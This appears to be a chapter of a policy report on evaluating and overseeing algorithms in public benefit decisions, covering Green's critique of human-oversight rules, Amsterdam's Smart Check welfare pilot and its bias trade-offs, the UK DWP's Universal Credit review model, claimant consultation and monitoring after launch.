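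In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 claims and should refuse 100 of them. Its old model flags 150 claims, 70 of them correctly. Staff know the model is unreliable, so they read every file. They dismiss 70 of the 80 mistaken flags, wrongly dismiss 5 correct ones, and spot 10 of the 30 bad claims the model missed. The agency then buys a better model, which flags 100 claims, 80 of them correctly. Staff soon trust it, so they refuse every claim it flags and pay the rest.

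| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 89% | 96% |
| Good claims refused after staff review | 10 | 20 |
| Bad claims paid after staff review | 25 | 20 |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 96.5% | 96% |

The new model is seven points more accurate, but the final decisions are slightly worse and the agency refuses twice as many entitled people. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research in which a more accurate algorithm did not always lead to the best outcome. Evidence on how decision systems behave inside organisations is limited, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions.

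An agency can gather its own evidence in five stages, and expose few people to harm until it knows more.

| Stage | What to measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to automate | Wrongful refusals, delay and cost in the present process | How the software would perform |
| Replay old cases | The model's wrongful refusals or flags, overall and by group | How staff will respond |
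| Run silently beside staff | Disagreements with staff on new cases, and who was right | Whether staff will follow it, and how claimants will react |
| Pilot with real staff and claimants | Override rates and their outcomes, appeals, delay, people who give up | Rare faults and slow changes |
| Monitor after launch | The same measures, with random checks of decided cases | How the old process would now perform, unless some cases still go through it |

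### Whether to automate at all

In the first stage, which needs no software, the agency finds out how often its staff wrongly refuse people and how long claimants wait. It then considers whether a shorter form or more caseworkers would help more than a model. Green argues that a promise of human oversight often lets governments avoid this question.

In one collection of 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents on human oversight of government algorithms, 20 restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

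Green found little evidence that any of the three approaches works. An agency can avoid the first kind of rule by adding a token reviewer. The second depends on staff judging which recommendations to override, which most of the research he reviewed suggests they do badly. The third requires reviewers to understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information. But in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than the original job.

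These policies can also do harm by making a poor system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

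Oversight also shifts blame down to the people using the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man following a mistaken facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green's alternative is "institutional oversight", which has two stages. The agency must first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the algorithm improves on what staff do alone and that the planned human oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a reviewer does not make it acceptable. The agency then publishes the justification, which the public must review and approve before the agency can use the algorithm.

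Newer studies are less discouraging than Green's survey. In the child protection field experiments described earlier, workers made better decisions with a risk score than without one. But the experiments tested particular tools in particular offices, so they support his demand that each agency produce evidence for its own system.

One objection is that public review is slow. If a new system would prevent 200 wrongful refusals of benefits a month, 1,800 people will be wrongly refused during a nine-month review. Another objection is that human decisions would seldom pass the same test. Nine in ten of the bail judges studied earlier did worse than an algorithm, and few agencies could prove that their caseworkers treat every group fairly. If only software has to pass, the review will keep bad human decisions in place.

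The second objection is a good reason to review the present process as well and compare it with the new system. Green's test is already partly such a comparison, because it is about whether the algorithm improves human decisions. Matching the length of the review to the stakes answers the first objection. A tool that finds people who have not claimed a benefit needs less scrutiny than one that can delay a payment. Review can also run while the agency builds the system. Amsterdam began designing its welfare model in 2019 but did not inform the city council until March 2023, the month it had chosen for the launch.

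### Replaying old cases in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit a home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city designed a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more applications with serious errors and save €2.4 million a year.

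The city took unusual care. The model used 15 characteristics, and the city excluded gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. People could trace each score to the characteristics behind it. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry lists assessments of the effects on privacy and human rights, and staff training to counter automation bias. In the process it describes, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would decide the claim.

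The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated those the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This test shows how often a flag is wrong but gives much less information about mistakes in unflagged applications, which is the selective labels problem again. The model had also been trained on 3,400 past investigations, so it could have reproduced the investigators' habits.

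Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The second row suggests that the model was unfair to people without Dutch nationality, who were about 30 per cent more likely to face a needless investigation. The third row suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often wrong. The city chose the second row as its test because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst, as the model wrongly flagged them almost twice as often as applicants with a Western nationality.

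To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities whose applications had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the rest. This weakened the link the model had learned between serious errors and characteristics that are more common among non-Western applicants.

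The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and the model became more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly. Lighthouse Reports explains that some such trade-off is unavoidable if the true rate of serious errors differs between groups. Choosing which gap to close is therefore a policy decision that a programmer should not make alone.

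The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. After the correction, Smart Check looked fairer than the caseworkers, and it was 20 per cent more accurate in internal tests.

### Running silently beside staff

In a silent run, the software produces a result for every new claim, but neither staff nor claimants see it. Staff decide as usual, and the agency compares their decisions with the software's results. Experienced caseworkers then review a sample of the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the software. If the software and staff disagree on 300 of 5,000 claims and the reviewers side with staff in 200 of those, the software isn't ready to launch.

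A silent run can also show that current claims differ from those in the training data. More than half of the cases in Smart Check's training data had been worth investigating, whereas Amsterdam's caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such data can easily flag too many people when applied to current claims. In a silent run, the agency would see this in the number of flags before an investigator visited anyone.

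American states can do something similar with the Medicaid work requirement. They can choose a grace period until June 2027, which gives them time to test their checks without cutting people off. Suppose a state checks 200,000 adults and cannot confirm from its records that 30,000 of them are working or exempt. It phones a random 1,000 of the 30,000 and finds that 700 have jobs or count as "medically frail". At that rate, about 21,000 people would have lost their insurance by mistake. The calls take 500 hours at half an hour each, and they also show which records were missing.

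People may ignore a call or letter when nothing depends on it, so the test could overstate how many will fail to reply later. The state should send some of them the real notice, clearly stating that their insurance is safe for now, and see whether they understand the notice. States that built their systems around the blocked impairment test especially need the time.

### A pilot with real staff and claimants

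The agency needs a pilot to learn whether staff will follow the software and whether claimants will finish the new form, because a silent run cannot test either. Ideally, the pilot would assign people at random to the old or the new process.

People who give up on an application are easy to miss because nobody refuses them. Suppose 5,000 people start an application under the old process and 5,000 under the new one. The new process wrongly refuses 40 fewer people, so it looks better. But 550 people abandon their applications, compared with 400 under the old process. If the agency phones the people who gave up and finds that 60 per cent of them qualified, then another 90 entitled people went without the benefit under the new process, more than twice as many as it spared from a wrong refusal.

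Averages can also hide delay. If 95 per cent of claimants wait six days and the rest wait 46, the average is only eight days. The longer waits are probably for cases that went to a caseworker, so the agency should report waiting times for those cases separately. It should also reopen a sample of overrides and of accepted recommendations to see which were right. Some appeals will be decided only after the pilot ends, and the agency should wait for those decisions before it expands the system.

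Amsterdam ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. The model was supposed to flag fewer people than caseworkers did but flagged more, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias also reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

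Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, a problem that raising it could have fixed. The reversal is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, the gap would be about 1.4 times its standard error. A pilot of this size can't reliably measure a small bias, though it can detect a large one.

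The published accounts also disagree about the design. According to the Pulitzer Center, a caseworker reviewed every application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the model with the caseworkers. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city lost the best evidence on whether the bias was worse than before.

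The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was "a bit like no decision", because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. He has a point, and the city several times postponed a report it had promised on human bias in the welfare process. Stopping was still reasonable, since the model led to more investigations without finding more errors. But the city should also have treated its caseworkers' bias as a result of the test and tried to correct it.

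### The British live test

The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that helps select Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026) reports that staff will make all the decisions, and that researchers warn the model could put some claimants at a disadvantage. The assurance about staff does not address the model's influence on whose claims they review.

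In October 2026 an MP asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals it had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups such as women and disabled people. The department replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates (UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)). The reply is compatible with the test, because a review checks whether a claim is correct and is not a fraud investigation, though a review can also do harm.

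Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) describes the case of Jane, a 64-year-old woman in Bristol with a history of suicidal thoughts. A review that began in August 2024 led her to attempt suicide, and her doctor told the department that she was at risk. The review ended in July 2025 with a demand for nearly £2,000. The department is supposed to leave at least six months between reviews, but it started another within three months. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026, and opened another in November. It is unclear whether a model had any part in selecting her for review.

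If the department measured only the money it identified through reviews, it would count Jane's first review as a success. A complaints body later found that the department had given her wrong advice about service charges, one of the subjects of that review. The live test should therefore also count how often the same person is selected, how many claimants ask for help and how long they wait for it.

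The department has published some results for an earlier model, which scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. In evidence to a parliamentary committee, DWP said the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is at most about £700 per rejected request. To judge whether the model was worth using, the committee would also need to know how many valid requests it delayed or led staff to reject.

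A fair test of the new model would include a random sample of claims. If reviewers find errors in 250 of 1,000 claims the model selected and in 100 of 1,000 random ones, the model is clearly better than chance. The random sample would also show which errors the model misses and whether it selects some groups more often than their errors justify. Reviewers should count underpayments as well. Many people in the random sample would face a review even though nothing about their claims prompted it, so the department should leave out anyone it knows a review could seriously harm.

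### What claimants and caseworkers contribute

Claimants could have told the department what repeated reviews are like long before the complaints body did. They also know which questions they misunderstand and which documents cost money to obtain. Caseworkers know which fields their colleagues fill with guesses and how long it takes to check a flag. Cherns's principle that people should correct problems close to where they arise depends on this knowledge.

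In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights organisation, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue that people who receive benefits should have a say in whether an agency adopts a system and in how it is designed, used and overseen. They warn that agencies can overlook early design and the period long after launch. Oversight also takes staff, time and money, which an agency that automates to save money may not want to provide.

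Their advice draws on earlier research and a workshop with claimants, officials and experts, and they acknowledge that little research exists on what oversight should look like in practice. They also cite Green to support the claim that human oversight improves outcomes, but he concluded that people generally cannot provide the protection that policies expect. The case for involving claimants doesn't depend on that claim, because claimants contribute facts nobody else has.

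In 2021, Amsterdam presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others. The members' comments led the city to use fewer characteristics and leave out age. But they objected to the whole project, and in March 2022 they asked the city to stop it because it affected citizens' fundamental rights and only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

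The arithmetic partly supports them. Of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent. A model that caught 24 of those and wrongly flagged a tenth of the 970 others would flag 121 people, 97 of them by mistake. But Smart Check also looked for serious honest errors, which are more common than fraud, so a larger share of its flags would have been useful.

The city continued anyway. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the whole committee would never have supported the project. He may have been right, and it isn't obvious that 15 people should be able to veto a service that taxpayers fund and about 35,000 residents use. But the elected city council learned of the project too late to weigh the objection.

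Consultation changes little if an agency has already decided to build the system and asks only how, if nobody has to answer the objections, or if the people consulted never see the test results. An agency can avoid these problems by announcing at the start which decisions are still open and agreeing with claimants which results would end the pilot. It could also pay claimants for their time and recruit some who have given up on a claim, since those who attend meetings may be the ones who cope best with forms.

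Claimants may also suggest a better use for the money. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam councillor, raised the possibility of hiring more people for personal contact with residents. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

### Monitoring after launch

A system that passes its pilot can still fail later, when a law changes, a supplier updates a model or experienced staff leave. The agency should therefore keep reopening a random sample of refused claims, as it would if it suspected a fault. Suppose it refuses 10,000 claims every three months and reopens 400 of them. If 20 of those 400 were wrongly refused, the error rate for all refusals is about 5 per cent, give or take two points, and roughly 500 people have lost money they were due.

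The rate in a small group can be much higher than the overall rate. If one claimant in 20 is self-employed, a random sample of 400 files will contain only about 20 from self-employed people, too few to judge the rate for that group. The agency should therefore draw an extra sample from any group that appeared to be at risk in the pilot.

Some measures mislead on their own. Appeals may fall because decisions have improved or because a new letter is harder to understand. If they do, the agency can ask 50 refused claimants to explain their letter in their own words. Staff may override the model less often because it has improved or because they have stopped reading files. If this happens, the agency can slip a few old files with known mistakes into the queue and count how many of the mistakes staff catch.

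It also helps to keep a small random share of cases, perhaps 5 per cent, in the old process for the first year. If waiting times rise in both groups, the cause is probably a shortage of staff or a surge in claims rather than the software. Some people will get the worse process, whichever that turns out to be, so the agency should end the comparison once the result is clear.

Someone also needs the power to act on the results. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban define oversight to include the power to change, suspend or end a system. An agency can set the conditions in advance, for example that it will suspend automatic refusals if more than 3 per cent of a random sample are wrong. It also needs another way to make decisions if it stops using the system. Amsterdam could stop Smart Check because its caseworkers still knew how to screen applications. Michigan's unemployment agency had replaced hundreds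 of reviewers with MiDAS, so it would have had to hire and train people before it could switch the software off.
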